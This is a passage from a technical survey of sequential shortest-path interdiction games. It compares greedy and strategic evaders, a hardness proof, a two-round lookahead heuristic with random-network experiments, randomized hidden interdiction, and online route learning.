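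The problem is simpler with two rounds and no initial knowledge. After round 1, the interdictor knows a single path, so any nonempty set of up to k arcs on that path is optimal under the greedy rule, and the semi-oracle picks the one that costs the evader most. The evader has to choose a first path P that minimises

ℓ(P) + max { z(G[A \ I]) : I ⊆ P, |I| ≤ k }

So a good first path is short, and its arcs are poor places to put blocks. In the five-node network with k = 2, the choices are:

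| First path | Cost in round 1 | Interdictor's reply | Cost in round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1→2→3→4 | 3 | 1→2 and 3→4 | 10 | 13 |
| 1→2→4 | 4 | 1→2 and 2→4 | 4 | 8 |
| 1→3→4 | 4 | 1→3 and 3→4 | 4 | 8 |
| 1→5→4 | 10 | 1→5 and 5→4 | 3 | 13 |

The greedy evader takes 1→2→3→4, which reveals both 1→2 and 3→4. Blocking these two arcs closes every short path. The strategic evader takes a path that is 1 longer in round 1 but reveals only one of these arcs, so its path in round 2 is 6 shorter than the greedy evader's.

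The gap can be arbitrarily large. If the detour through node 5 had length 1,000 instead of 10, the greedy evader would travel 1,003 and the strategic evader would still travel 8. Greedy evasion therefore does not approximate the best plan within any constant factor.

### When the game lasts longer

A plan that is best for two rounds can be a bad start to a longer game. Suppose the evader follows the two-round plan in the five-node network and then keeps playing:

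| Evader | Costs in rounds 1 to 5 | Total after 2 | Total after 3 | Total after 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 3, 10, 4, 4, 10 | 13 | 17 | 31 |
| Two-round plan | 4, 4, 10, 10, 10 | 8 | 18 | 38 |

By round 3, the evader with the two-round plan has revealed both paths of cost 4. The interdictor closes them by blocking 1→2 and 3→4. This also closes the cheapest path, 1→2→3→4, although the interdictor has never seen the arc 2→3, so the evader never gets to use that path. The greedy evader uses each of the three short paths once.

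In other cases, planning helps no matter how long the game lasts. One example is the version of the network with an extra arc 1→4 at cost 10, where the interdictor initially knows 1→3, 1→4, 1→5 and 5→4. In round 1, the interdictor closes the two routes it knows. A greedy evader takes 1→2→3→4 at cost 3, and every later round costs it 10. If the evader takes 1→3→4 first, at cost 4, the interdictor still knows none of the arcs of 1→2→4, so the evader can use that path in round 2, also at cost 4. From round 3 on, each round costs 10. This plan saves 5 in total in any game of two or more rounds.

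The example is adapted from one by Ketkov and Prokopyev in which the interdictor also knows 2→4 at the start. They report the same saving, but in their version it depends on how the interdictor breaks ties. A greedy semi-oracle could block 2→4 and 3→4 in round 2, since that pair is as good as any other on the known network, and the evader's shortest path in that round would have length 10.

### A limit on what planning can save

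A greedy interdictor's prediction never falls below z*, so any open path that consists only of known arcs costs at least z*. To pay less than z*, the evader has to use an arc that the interdictor has not seen. If m arcs are unknown at the start, this can happen in at most m rounds, and each such round saves at most z* − z(G), the difference between the full-information value and the cost of the shortest path with no blocks. Therefore

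L_T ≥ T·z* − m·(z* − z(G))

This bound holds for every evader and every way of breaking ties. The evader's average cost per round cannot stay below z* by any fixed amount as the game gets longer. A greedy interdictor's regret is therefore bounded against a strategic evader too, provided the interdictor blocks k most vital arcs of the observed network in every round.

Counting the paths shorter than z* gives a better bound on small networks. Once the evader has used a path, the interdictor knows all of its arcs, so each of these short paths is useful only once. In the five-node network with k = 2, the three short paths can save at most 7 + 6 + 6 = 19. The greedy evader has saved all of this by round 4, so no plan can do better over four or more rounds. Over three rounds, the evader could get below the greedy total of 17 only by using the three short paths one after another, which the semi-oracle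 can prevent. On this network, with no initial knowledge, planning helps only if the game lasts exactly two rounds.

The bound is much looser on a large network, where m may be in the hundreds. A strategic evader may then be able to save in many rounds, and the order in which it reveals arcs can greatly affect the total.

### Why the best plan is hard to find

Even checking that a plan is allowed can be hard, because it requires working out the interdictor's blocks, which means solving the NP-hard k most vital arcs problem. Ketkov and Prokopyev proved that the evader's own choice adds further difficulty. On a class of networks where the interdictor's problem is easy, it is still NP-complete to decide whether the evader can keep the total cost of two rounds within a given limit.

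The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses, each with three literals, and a literal is either a variable or its negation. The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes at least one literal true in every clause. For a formula with n variables and r clauses, the network has two roads from s to f:

- The variable road passes through one fork for each variable. One branch of the fork stands for the variable and the other for its negation. Each branch contains a zero-cost arc for every place where the variable appears in the formula, with arcs of cost 1 before, between and after them.
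- The clause road passes through the clauses in order. At each clause, the evader can choose among three zero-cost arcs borrowed from the variable road, one for each literal in the clause. All the other arcs on this road also cost nothing.

The interdictor knows the links between clauses from the start and blocks them in round 1. The evader must then take the variable road, which has length 3r + n whichever branches the evader chooses.

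Each arc of the variable road also has a high-cost backup that the interdictor knows about but cannot remove. Blocking an arc on the evader's first path therefore lengthens the known path by the extra cost of the backup. This extra cost is largest for the zero-cost arcs, so the interdictor blocks those first, and it has enough budget to block them all. The interdictor's problem is easy here because it only has to rank the arcs of one path by cost.

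In round 2, the links between clauses are open again. The evader can travel the clause road at zero cost if every clause still has an open zero-cost arc, which must be on a branch the evader did not use in round 1. This condition means that every clause has a true literal, where the unused branches represent the true literals. The evader can therefore keep the total cost to 3r + n exactly when the formula is satisfiable. With three variables and three clauses, for instance, the first path costs 12 and the second costs 0.

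The arc costs in this network are only 0, 1 and the cost of a backup, which can be as low as 2. The problem is therefore strongly NP-complete, meaning it is hard even when all the numbers are small. Unless P = NP, it has no fully polynomial-time approximation scheme, an algorithm that gets within any chosen percentage of the best plan in time polynomial in both the size of the network and the precision required. Ketkov and Prokopyev leave open whether a fast algorithm can always get within some constant factor of the best plan. They also leave open how hard the problem is when k is a small fixed number, since the budget in their proof grows with the formula.

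The proof depends on what the interdictor knows at the start. Without that knowledge, the interdictor could not block the links between clauses in round 1, and the evader could use the free road immediately.

### Good plans for two rounds

If the interdictor starts with no information and the game lasts two rounds, the evader can rule out most paths in advance. Ketkov and Prokopyev prove that, when no two paths have the same cost, the best plan is either the greedy one or a pair of different paths that each share at least one arc with the overall shortest path.

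Let D be the length of the greedy evader's second path. The interdictor has closed every path shorter than D by blocking only arcs of the shortest path, since those are the only arcs it knows. Every path shorter than D therefore shares an arc with the shortest path.

In a plan that beats the greedy one, both paths must cost less than D. If one cost D or more, the other would have to cost less than the shortest path, which is impossible. Any path that shares no arc with the shortest path costs at least D, so both paths must share an arc with it. Neither path can be the shortest path itself. If the evader takes the shortest path first, the second path costs at least D. If the evader saves it for round 2, the first path must share no arc with it, because the semi-oracle would block a shared arc, and the first path then costs at least D.

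The evader can therefore ignore every path of length D or more and every path that avoids the shortest path completely. In the five-node network with k = 2, D is 10, so the only alternatives to the greedy plan are 1→2→4 and 1→3→4.

With a budget of 1, the greedy plan is always best under these conditions. The interdictor forces the greedy evader onto a path of length D by blocking a single arc, so that arc lies on every path shorter than D. A better plan would have to use two of those shorter paths, but taking the first would reveal the arc, and the interdictor could then block it to close the second.

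This result can fail if the interdictor knows even one arc at the start. Suppose a network has arcs s→u, u→f, s→v and v→u, each with cost 1, and a direct arc s→f with cost 4. The interdictor has one block, knows only s→u, and blocks it in round 1. A greedy evader takes s→v→u→f at cost 3. The interdictor then blocks u→f, which closes both routes it knows, and the evader takes the direct arc at cost 4, for a total of 7. If the evader takes the direct arc first, the interdictor has to move its block there, because that arc is the only complete route the interdictor knows. This reopens s→u, so the evader can take s→u→f at cost 2, for a total of 6. The first path in this plan shares no arc with the shortest path, so the rule about shared arcs fails here too.

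When the blocking budget k is large and the interdictor has no initial knowledge, the evader should use two arc-disjoint paths, which have no arc in common. If k is at least the number of arcs on the first path, the semi-oracle blocks all of them, and the second path cannot reuse any. If k is this large for every path worth considering, the evader only needs to find the pair of disjoint paths with the lowest total cost. This is a minimum-cost flow problem with two units of flow and a capacity of one unit on each arc, and standard methods solve it quickly.

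The hardness proof also uses a large budget and two disjoint paths. That case is harder because, given what the interdictor initially knows, some arcs are closed in round 1 only, so the evader cannot treat the two rounds alike. Ketkov and Prokopyev modelled their proof on an earlier one about finding two disjoint paths when an arc can have a different cost for each path.

### When neither simple plan works

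For budgets between these extremes, the evader's best plan may be neither greedy nor disjoint. In one of Ketkov and Prokopyev's networks, the interdictor can block three arcs, and the shortest path visits nodes 1 to 11 in order and has length 0. After a greedy evader takes this path, the interdictor blocks 1→2, 4→5 and 10→11, and the evader's second path has length 11. Any two disjoint paths also have a total length of at least 11.

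The evader can get the total down to 10 by taking a path in round 1 that costs 1 and skips node 2, which keeps the arc 1→2 hidden. The interdictor then uses all three blocks to close the routes of cost 8. It has none left for 10→11, so the evader can take 1→10→11 at cost 9. Both evader paths use 10→11, so this plan is not disjoint.

Disjoint plans can also be far worse than greedy ones. Suppose a road has 20 stages, each with one free arc and one arc of cost 10, and the interdictor has two blocks. The greedy evader's path costs 0 in round 1 and 20 in round 2, because the interdictor can force it onto only two expensive arcs. Two disjoint paths together must use all 20 expensive arcs, which costs 200. In general, if each expensive arc costs M, the disjoint plan costs M|A|/2, as Ketkov and Prokopyev calculate, while the greedy plan costs 2M however long the road is.

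This network technically breaks the rule that k arcs must not form a cut, since blocking both arcs of one stage would leave the evader no path. Adding a second arc of cost 10 to each stage fixes this without changing either total.

### Looking two rounds ahead

Because the exact problem is hard, Ketkov and Prokopyev designed a heuristic that works for any number of rounds and any initial knowledge. It is based on the rule about shared arcs, although that rule holds only for two rounds and no initial knowledge. At each decision, the evader does the following:

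1. Find the shortest open path P, work out how the interdictor would respond to it, and find the shortest path open after that. The sum of the two costs is the greedy total.
2. Choose q arcs of P, pretend that they are closed as well, and find the shortest path that remains. This is a candidate for the first path.
3. Drop the candidate unless it shares an arc with P and costs less than α times the greedy total.
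4. Work out the interdictor's response to the candidate and the shortest path open after that. Record the pair if its total is the lowest so far.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every other set of q arcs on P.

If some pair of paths beats the greedy total, the evader uses both paths and then plans again. Otherwise, it takes P and plans again after one round.

In the experiments, q was 2 and α was 0.5, so a candidate had to be shorter than the average length of the two greedy paths. A larger q produces candidates that differ more from P but are also likely to be longer. If P has ten arcs, there are 45 pairs to try, so the number of interdiction problems stays manageable, although each one may be hard.

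In the five-node network with k = 2 and no initial knowledge, the greedy total is 13, so a candidate must cost less than 6.5. Closing 2→3 and 3→4 yields the candidate 1→2→4, and the heuristic finds the plan that costs 8. In a five-round game, its total cost would be 38, compared with 31 for greedy evasion, because it doesn't account for costs beyond the second round.

### Tests on random networks

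Ketkov and Prokopyev compared the heuristic with greedy evasion on three types of random network:

- Layered networks had ten layers, with a single node in the first and last layers and four to six nodes in each of the others. Arcs could skip layers, but longer skips were rarer and tended to cost more.
- Uniform networks had 50 nodes, with a 50 per cent chance of an arc from any node to any other.
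- Barabási–Albert networks also had 50 nodes. They grow one node at a time, and each new node tends to link to nodes that already have many links.

The interdictor initially knew the arcs of at most five routes. Ten experiments, with 50 networks each, were run for every combination of network type, budget from 1 to 10, and game length of 2, 5 or 10 rounds. The table shows the average percentage of networks on which the heuristic had a lower, equal or higher total cost than greedy evasion over ten rounds, when the interdictor had perfect feedback.

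| Budget k | Layered: lower / equal / higher | Uniform: lower / equal / higher | Barabási–Albert: lower / equal / higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 / 94.4 / 0.4 | 1.2 / 98.8 / 0.0 | 3.2 / 96.2 / 0.6 |
| 5 | 44.2 / 34.0 / 21.8 | 24.8 / 61.4 / 13.8 | 40.0 / 37.6 / 22.4 |
| 10 | 61.8 / 14.3 / 23.9 | 41.6 / 40.2 / 18.2 | 57.8 / 19.7 / 22.4 |

The heuristic won more often than it lost for every budget and type of network. It made little difference when the interdictor had only one block, and its share of wins tended to rise with the budget. Ketkov and Prokopyev explain that an interdictor with more blocks forces a greedy evader to reveal new arcs faster, then uses those arcs to choose better blocks. Larger budgets also make disjoint paths more attractive, and the best pair of disjoint paths usually differs from the greedy pair.

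The many ties at k = 1 do not prove that greedy evasion is nearly optimal there, because the comparison is with only one heuristic, which may miss better plans, and nobody computed the best possible total. In two-round games on layered networks, the heuristic beat greedy evasion 4 per cent of the time even at k = 1. This was possible only because the interdictor had initial knowledge.

Longer games gave the heuristic more chances both to gain and to go wrong. On layered networks with ten blocks, the results were:

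| Rounds | Lower cost than greedy | Equal | Higher cost than greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.0% | 80.0% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 46.4% | 42.8% | 10.8% |
| 10 | 61.8% | 14.3% | 23.9% |

Over two rounds, the heuristic cannot do worse than the greedy plan, because it departs from that plan only when it has found a pair of paths with a shorter total length. Over longer games, it can do worse in the same way as in the five-node network. Among networks where the two totals differed, the heuristic's total was lower on 81 per cent over five rounds and 72 per cent over ten.

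These figures count wins and do not measure how much the evader saved. Ketkov and Prokopyev conclude that the evader should prefer the heuristic, but this follows only if its losses are not much larger than its gains. If each win on the layered networks lowered the evader's cost by 1 and each loss raised it by 3, the heuristic would raise the evader's average cost over ten rounds with ten blocks.

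The results for ten blocks are also less reliable because ten blocks can often cut a layered network completely, which the rules of the game exclude. The source of a layered network has only about nine outgoing arcs on average. Many Barabási–Albert networks have the same problem, and Ketkov and Prokopyev do not say how they handled such cases. The uniform networks are more reliable for large budgets, since their sources have about 25 outgoing arcs on average. The heuristic won on 41.6 per cent of these networks and lost on 18.2 per cent.

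In a second set of tests, the interdictor saw the cost of each newly revealed arc with a random error of up to 20 per cent, but the results changed little. Over ten rounds with ten blocks, the heuristic won on 59.5 per cent of layered networks and lost on 24.3 per cent. It still never lost over two rounds, which suggests that the evader could predict the interdictor's replies exactly despite the noise. The tests therefore show that the heuristic can handle an interdictor who misjudges costs, but they do not show how it performs when the evader is unsure what the interdictor believes.

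The computation was fast. A whole ten-round game took about two seconds or less on average, on an ordinary computer.

### How an interdictor should respond

An interdictor who suspects a strategic evader should not treat a correct prediction as proof that its blocks are optimal. The proof in *Sequential Shortest Path Interdiction with Incomplete Information* assumes that the evader never takes a path longer than z*, but a strategic evader may deliberately take one.

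The earlier example with a budget of 1 and a full-information value of 8 shows the danger. The interdictor initially knows two routes of cost 20, s→f and s→x→f, and blocks s→f. A greedy evader takes the hidden route s→u→f at cost 3 and pays 72 in total over ten rounds. An evader who plans ahead can instead take s→x→f in round 1 and pay 20, just as the interdictor predicted. If the interdictor then follows the greedy rule and repeats its block for the rest of the game, the evader pays 3 in each of the other nine rounds, for a total of 47. The evader pays less this way than by playing greedily in any game of six or more rounds.

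The interdictor can fix this by recomputing the k most vital arcs every round, even if its last prediction was correct, and keeping its old blocks only while they are still among the best. On this network, no evader can then get the ten-round total below 72, because only two paths are shorter than 8 and the evader can benefit from each only once. The interdictor loses nothing by recomputing against a greedy evader, since blocks that have passed the test stay optimal.

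A path that costs more than the interdictor predicts also proves that the evader is not greedy, because a greedy evader never takes such a path. Without a higher cost, the interdictor can't tell whether the evader is greedy or strategic. In the five-node network, the interdictor has no earlier route to compare with the strategic evader's first path, because that path is its first observation.

Ketkov and Prokopyev advise interdictors with few blocks that greedy blocking may be good enough, because greedy evasion is then often close to the best the evader can do. An interdictor with many blocks has more reason to plan ahead, because the evader then has a reason to plan ahead too. This advice is based mainly on counts of wins, so it is uncertain how much an interdictor with many blocks would lose by staying greedy. Ketkov and Prokopyev did not design or test an interdictor who plans ahead.

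*Sequential Shortest Path Interdiction with Incomplete Information and Limited Feedback* extends its approach to a strategic evader who does not always take a shortest path, but its experiments used an evader who sometimes took the second-shortest path at random. When Yang and colleagues raised the rate of these detours from a tenth to a half, the greedy interdictor's total regret on random networks with right-skewed costs fell for seven of the eight network sizes. With 50 nodes, it fell from 506 to 372. Random detours mostly lengthen the evader's path without exploiting anything the interdictor does, so these tests provide little evidence about an evader who chooses detours to mislead.

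Planning ahead may not help the interdictor if it knows too little. In the two-round game on the five-node network, it knows only arcs 1→2 and 2→4 after the strategic evader's first journey. No choice of blocks on those arcs can force a cost above 4 in round 2, so the evader's total cost would still be 8 against an interdictor who planned perfectly but could block only known arcs.

More blocks would not help the interdictor either. In the version with the extra arc 1→4, where three blocks cannot cut the network, a third block leaves the strategic evader's total at 8. But an interdictor with two blocks that knows 3→4 from the start can block it in round 1, leaving the evader a cheapest route of cost 4. Taking that route reveals 1→2, so the interdictor can block 1→2 and 3→4 in round 2 and force a cost of 10. The evader's lowest possible total is then 14, which greedy evasion also achieves.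 Knowing 3→4 in advance therefore lets the interdictor raise the strategic evader's total by 6, from 8 to 14.

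## An evader who cannot see the blocks or misjudges the costs

So far the evader has seen every block before setting out and has known the cost of every arc. Both assumptions favour the evader. An interdictor who can hide its blocks can often force a higher expected cost by placing them at random. If the evader misjudges the costs, an interdictor who knows about the errors can lead it onto a path that costs more than the evader expects.

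### Two routes and a hidden delay

Suppose two separate routes lead from s to f, route A at cost 1 and route B at cost 2, and the interdictor can add a delay of 3 to one of them. If the evader can see the delay, the interdictor should put it on A, and the evader takes B at cost 2. If the evader can't see it, each player has to choose without knowing the other's choice. The evader then pays:

| | Evader takes A | Evader takes B |
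|---|---|---|
| Delay on A | 4 | 2 |
| Delay on B | 1 | 5 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the interdictor always delays A, the evader switches to B. The interdictor then does better to delay B, which sends the evader back to A, and so on. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) uses a similar cycle, with two routes and one sensor, to prove that a game of this kind need not have an equilibrium in fixed choices.

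The players can instead use mixed strategies, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities. If the interdictor delays A with probability p, the expected costs are:

- Route A: 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p
- Route B: 2p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 3p

The evader will take the route with the lower expected cost, so the interdictor wants that cost to be as high as possible. It is highest when the two routes' expected costs are equal, at p = 2/3, where both are 3. If the evader takes A with probability q, its expected cost is 2 + 2q when the delay is on A and 5 − 4q when it is on B. These are equal at q = 1/2, where both are 3.

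The interdictor can therefore guarantee an expected cost of at least 3, and the evader can guarantee at most 3, so the value of the game is 3. The cost would be 2 if the evader could see the delay, and 4 if it had to announce its route first.

The interdictor only needs to hide where it places the delay in each round. Even if it published the probability of 2/3, the evader's expected path length would still be 3 on either route. This guarantee applies only to the average, and the length in a single round may be anything from 1 to 5, which matters to a courier who can't risk one very long trip.

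### Hidden delays and inspections on a network

On a larger network, the evader's expected cost depends only on how often the interdictor delays each arc. If arc a has a delay of length d_a with probability t_a, the expected cost of a path is the sum of c_a + d_a t_a over its arcs. The interdictor can achieve any probabilities that add up to at most k by drawing a set of at most k arcs from a suitable distribution.

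The interdictor's problem is therefore Israeli and Wood's program with the probabilities t_a in place of whole blocks. The interdictor can carry out a fractional solution when the delays are hidden, whereas such a solution gives only an upper bound on the interdictor's result when the evader sees them. Without whole blocks, the program is also linear and therefore solvable in polynomial time, while the problem with visible delays is NP-hard.

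In the five-node network, one visible delay of 2 raises the evader's cost from 3 to 4. If the interdictor instead secretly delays either 1→2 or 3→4 with equal probability, each of the three short paths has an expected cost of 5. Two visible delays of 50 raise the evader's cost to 10, while two hidden ones raise its expected cost to about 39.3. In the hidden case, the interdictor delays 1→2 and 3→4 about 41 per cent of the time, 1→5 and 1→2 about 29 per cent of the time, and 1→5 and 3→4 about 29 per cent of the time.

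If a hidden block closes an arc completely, the model must specify what happens when the evader reaches it. The evader might turn back, for example, or be caught. Washburn and Wood (1995), in *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction*, studied capture. Their interdictor inspects one arc, and an evader who uses that arc is detected with a known probability specific to the arc. The evader randomizes over paths to minimize the chance of detection, and the interdictor randomizes over arcs to maximize it. The model is a simplified representation of US and allied forces trying to stop drugs on river, road and air routes in Latin America and the Caribbean.

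A network can have exponentially many paths, but Washburn and Wood showed that network-flow methods find optimal strategies in polynomial time. Let r_a be the detection probability on arc a and y_a the probability that the evader's path uses it. If the interdictor inspects arc a, it detects the evader with probability r_a y_a. The evader wants to minimize the largest of these products, which is equivalent to solving a maximum-flow problem in which arc a has capacity 1/r_a. If the maximum flow is F, the chance of detection is 1/F. The interdictor inspects the arcs of a minimum cut, with probabilities proportional to their capacities.

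Suppose that in the five-node network an inspection detects the evader with probability 1 on the two arcs through node 5 and 0.5 on every other arc. The capacities are the reciprocals of these probabilities, 1 and 2. The maximum flow is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, so the chance of detection is 1/5, or 20 per cent. The interdictor inspects 1→2 and 1→3 with probability 0.4 each and 1→5 with probability 0.2. The evader takes 1→2→4 and 1→3→4 with probability 0.4 each and 1→5→4 with probability 0.2. Only detection matters in this model, so the evader uses even the route of cost 10.

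Washburn and Wood also solved versions with unknown origins and destinations, and versions with several interdictors or evaders. *MLN-EIGS* (2026) applies randomization to a police chase on a road network. Several police units act as one player and commit to a mixed strategy. A fugitive who knows the probabilities then picks the best way to reach an exit.

*Contested Route Planning* (2025) proves that even when the blocks are hidden from the traveller, finding an equilibrium is NP-hard if each arc has its own interdiction cost. In the proof, the traveller has only one path and so cannot randomize, and the interdictor must solve a knapsack problem to choose which arcs of that path to attack.

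### When several blocks land on the same arc

*The Shortest Path Interdiction Problem with Randomized Interdiction Strategies* (Holzmann and Smith, 2021) allows several interdictions to hit the same arc, with the arc's cost depending on how many do. The evader knows the probabilities of interdiction but not where the interdictions land, and takes the path with the lowest expected cost. If each hit adds the same amount to an arc's cost, the interdictor can again use linear programming. The problem is strongly NP-hard if each further hit adds more than the last (convex costs) or less (concave costs).

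Holzmann (2019), in *Network Interdiction under Uncertainty*, gives an example with three routes and two interdictions. The direct route costs 3.9 with no interdictions, 4.8 with one and 11.1 with two. The best fixed plan puts one interdiction on the direct route and one elsewhere, so the evader's cost is 4.8. The interdictor does better with a randomized plan in which each interdiction has an even chance of landing on the direct route and otherwise lands on another arc. Both land on the direct route a quarter of the time, which raises its expected cost to 6.15. The evader then does best by taking another route, at an expected cost of about 5.43.

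In the hard case with convex costs, the interdictor wants several hits to land on the same arc, so it does best to use the same probabilities for every interdiction. The difficulty, which differs from that of the other hard case, is deciding how many hits each arc should receive on average. Holzmann's proof uses the vertex cover problem and a network with gates much like the one Khachiyan and colleagues used.

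With concave costs, a second hit on an arc adds less than the first. Linear programming finds a good average number of hits for each arc, but the interdictor must then distribute the arcs so that two interdictions seldom hit the same one. This is as hard as dividing a list of numbers into groups of three with equal sums. Holzmann's fast method first assigns the whole-number part of each average, then spreads the rest evenly over the remaining interdictions. It achieves more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible gain over using the whole-number part alone.

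This difficulty arises because the interdictor in Holzmann's model draws the location of each interdiction separately. In the earlier model with hidden delays, a second delay on the same arc would also be wasted, but the problem was easy because the interdictor drew the whole set of arcs together. A commander who assigns all the patrols from one random draw can prevent the overlaps that can occur when patrols choose independently.

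In Holzmann's tests on 15 networks with 10 nodes, 27 arcs and four interdictions, a program based on random samples finished within two hours on only three. A general nonlinear solver converged on all 15 within 20 seconds, but it could not guarantee that its answers were optimal.

### Learning which routes to take

The evader must know the arc costs and the possible delays to compute its equilibrium strategy. If it doesn't, it can learn from its own journeys, which computer scientists study as the online shortest-path problem. In each round, a learner picks a path and then incurs the costs of the arcs on it. These costs can change arbitrarily between rounds and may depend on the learner's past choices. For the evader, an arc's cost in a given round includes any hidden delay.

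The evader's regret is its total cost minus the total cost of the best single path over the same rounds. In earlier sections, the interdictor's regret was measured against z* instead. The evader has to randomize to keep its regret low against an opponent who reacts, because such an opponent can always raise the cost of a predictable route.

György, Linder and colleagues (2007), in *The On-Line Shortest Path Problem Under Partial Monitoring*, give a method for an evader who sees the cost of each arc it uses. It scales the costs to lie between 0 and 1 and keeps a weight for every arc. In each round, the evader does the following:

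1. It usually draws a path with probability proportional to the product of its arcs' weights. Occasionally it draws from a fixed list of paths that together cover every arc.
2. It travels the path and records each arc's gain, which is 1 minus its cost.
3. It divides each gain by the probability that its path would include that arc. A gain on an arc that it uses one time in ten therefore counts ten times. Every arc also gets a small bonus, which is larger for rarely used arcs.
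4. It increases each arc's weight exponentially in the result.

The division corrects for how seldom the evader sees the costs of arcs it rarely uses. Because the weights belong to arcs, the evader also learns from one journey about every other path that shares an arc with it. A grid of 10 × 10 nodes, with arcs running only right and down, has 180 arcs but 48,620 corner-to-corner paths. A standard bandit method has a regret bound that grows with the square root of the number of paths, while the bound of György and colleagues grows with the square root of the number of arcs. Ignoring constants, the evader needs about 1/270 as many rounds with their method to get the same guarantee.

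The guarantees depend on the feedback. In the table, K is the number of arcs on the longest path, N is the number of paths, and |A| is the number of arcs. The bounds leave out constants and minor terms.

| What the evader learns after each journey | Bound on average regret per round |
|---|---|
| The cost of every arc in the network | K√(ln N / T) |
| The cost of each arc it used | K√(\|A\| ln N / T) |
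| Only the total cost, methods from 2004 and 2007 | proportional to 1/T^(1/3) |
| Only the total cost, method from 2025 | K√(\|A\| ln N / T) |

An evader may learn only the total cost of its path, not the cost of each arc. Awerbuch and Kleinberg (2004) showed in *Adaptive routing with end-to-end feedback* that such an evader can keep its total expected regret over T rounds to the order of T^(2/3), with a bound that grows only polynomially with the number of arcs. György and colleagues proved a bound of the same order that holds with high probability, even if the opponent reacts to the evader's past choices. They left open whether an algorithm could reach the order of √T with polynomial dependence on the number of arcs. Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000.

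Later researchers reached √T. *Efficient Near-Optimal Algorithm for Online Shortest Paths in Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Maiti, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives the first fast algorithm that does so with nearly the best possible dependence on the network, with high probability and against an opponent who reacts. It also proves that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. The algorithm's bound assumes that path totals lie between −1 and 1. Rescaled as in the table, it is of the same order as the 2007 bound for an evader who sees every arc's cost separately. All these results are for networks without cycles.

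### What happens when both sides learn

If both players have low regret, the average cost approaches the value of the game. Suppose the interdictor in the two-route game has delayed A in a fraction p of the T rounds. The evader's average cost per round would have been 1 + 3p if it had always taken A, and 5 − 3p if it had always taken B. For any p, at least one of these is no more than 3, so an evader with total regret R_E has an average cost of at most 3 + R_E/T per round.

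The same reasoning works for the interdictor, whose regret R_I is now the shortfall from the best fixed placement of the delay. Whatever fraction of the time the evader took A, one of the two placements would have cost it at least 3 per round. For any such game with value v, the two bounds together give

v − R_I/T ≤ average cost ≤ v + R_E/T

If both regrets grow more slowly than T, both ends of this range converge to v. In the two-route game, an evader who learns after each round where the delay was can use a standard weighting method to keep its expected regret below about 2.4√T. Its expected average cost is then at most 3.24 after 100 rounds and 3.03 after 10,000. Only the averages have to converge, and the players may keep switching routes in response to each other.

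Each player's guarantee holds even if the other isn't learning, but a player who meets it may still miss an easy gain. Suppose the interdictor always delays the route that the evader used last. An evader who alternates between the routes incurs costs of 1, 2, 1, 2, for an average of 1.5. Under the same sequence of delays, always taking A would have cost 2.5 on average. An evader could therefore average 1 more per round than necessary and still have no regret. Regret is measured against a fixed path under the same delays, so it ignores how a different path would have changed the interdictor's later choices. An evader with full knowledge of the game can take those choices into account.

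If visible blocks close some routes, a fixed path is no longer a fair benchmark, because it may be unavailable in some rounds. Researchers call this the "sleeping experts" problem. Their usual benchmark takes the best-ranked option available in each round, which is what the greedy evader does in the game of Ketkov and Prokopyev. In the two-round game on the five-node network, a greedy evader therefore has no regret by this measure, although its total cost is 13 and could have been 8. Ketkov and Prokopyev also point out that an earlier analysis of online shortest paths assumes "uniform mixing", which roughly means that random movement soon makes the starting point irrelevant. Deterministic strategies like theirs do not satisfy this assumption.

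### Evaders who never react

Some evaders neither see the blocks nor learn from them. *Optimal Interdiction of Unreactive Markovian Evaders* (Gutfraind, Hagberg and Pan, 2009) gives the example of bank robbers who don't know where the roadblocks are and have no time to work out the best escape route. The same model also covers evaders without intentions, such as Internet traffic.

In this model, the evader chooses its next arc at each node with fixed probabilities, regardless of how it got there. The interdictor knows these probabilities and picks a limited number of arcs to block to maximize the chance of capture. Each blocked arc has its own probability of stopping an evader that uses it.

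Suppose the evader in the five-node network picks each arc out of a node with equal probability and is always caught if it takes a blocked arc. The best single block is on 3→4, which the evader uses half the time. A second block on 1→5 raises the chance of capture to 5/6, and a third on 2→4 raises it to 1, so the three blocks add 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 in turn. By contrast, when blocking removed an arc and the evader could see this, the first block added 1 to the evader's cost and the second added 6.

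The gains shrink because the evader doesn't change its route. A new block can catch only those who would have slipped past the others, so it never helps more when other blocks are already in place. This property is called submodularity. Gutfraind and colleagues proved that the problem is still NP-hard with many evaders who take different routes, but left open whether it is hard with only one. Submodularity guarantees that an interdictor who repeatedly adds the best single arc gets at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible chance of capture. Choosing arcs one at a time has no such guarantee against an evader who sees the blocks, as the five-node network showed.

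The assumption is more plausible for a single escape than for a smuggling route used every week. Once the interdictor notices that an evader always takes the same route in the two-route game, the evader's cost is at least 4 per round, so a smuggler has a strong reason to start reacting.

### An interdictor who exploits the evader's errors

Now suppose the evader can see the blocks but is wrong about some of the costs. For any set of blocks, the path it chooses costs at least as much as the true shortest open path. So if the interdictor blocks k most vital arcs, the evader's path still costs at least z*. An interdictor who knows about the errors may be able to force a much higher cost.

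In the five-node network, suppose the evader thinks that 1→5 costs 3.5 when it really costs 10. With no blocks, the error is harmless, because the evader takes 1→2→3→4 at cost 3. If the interdictor blocks 2→3, the remaining short paths cost 4, so the evader takes the path through node 5, which it thinks costs 3.5, and incurs a cost of 10. Against a well-informed evader, the interdictor would need two blocks to achieve this.

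In Bayrak and Bailey's *Shortest path network interdiction with asymmetric information*, the interdictor maximizes the true cost of a path that the evader selects using its own, possibly wrong, costs. The two sets of costs make the natural formulation nonlinear, but Bayrak and Bailey convert it into a linear mixed-integer program. In their tests, the interdictor did better than in the usual model, where both sides have the same information. The thesis *Stochastic network interdiction* also includes variants in which the smuggler knows only some of the detector locations or judges the detection probabilities differently from the authorities.

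### Predicting costs from past data

An evader planning a route through unfamiliar territory may try to predict the costs from what it can observe. In Hartmann and Naghizadeh's model, the evader makes these predictions using data from earlier networks, for which it knows both the observations and the true costs. It can see the current blocks and knows how much delay they cause. The interdictor knows the true costs and can also reconstruct the evader's predictions. Hartmann and Naghizadeh justify this strong assumption by supposing that the interdictor has access to the same historical data.

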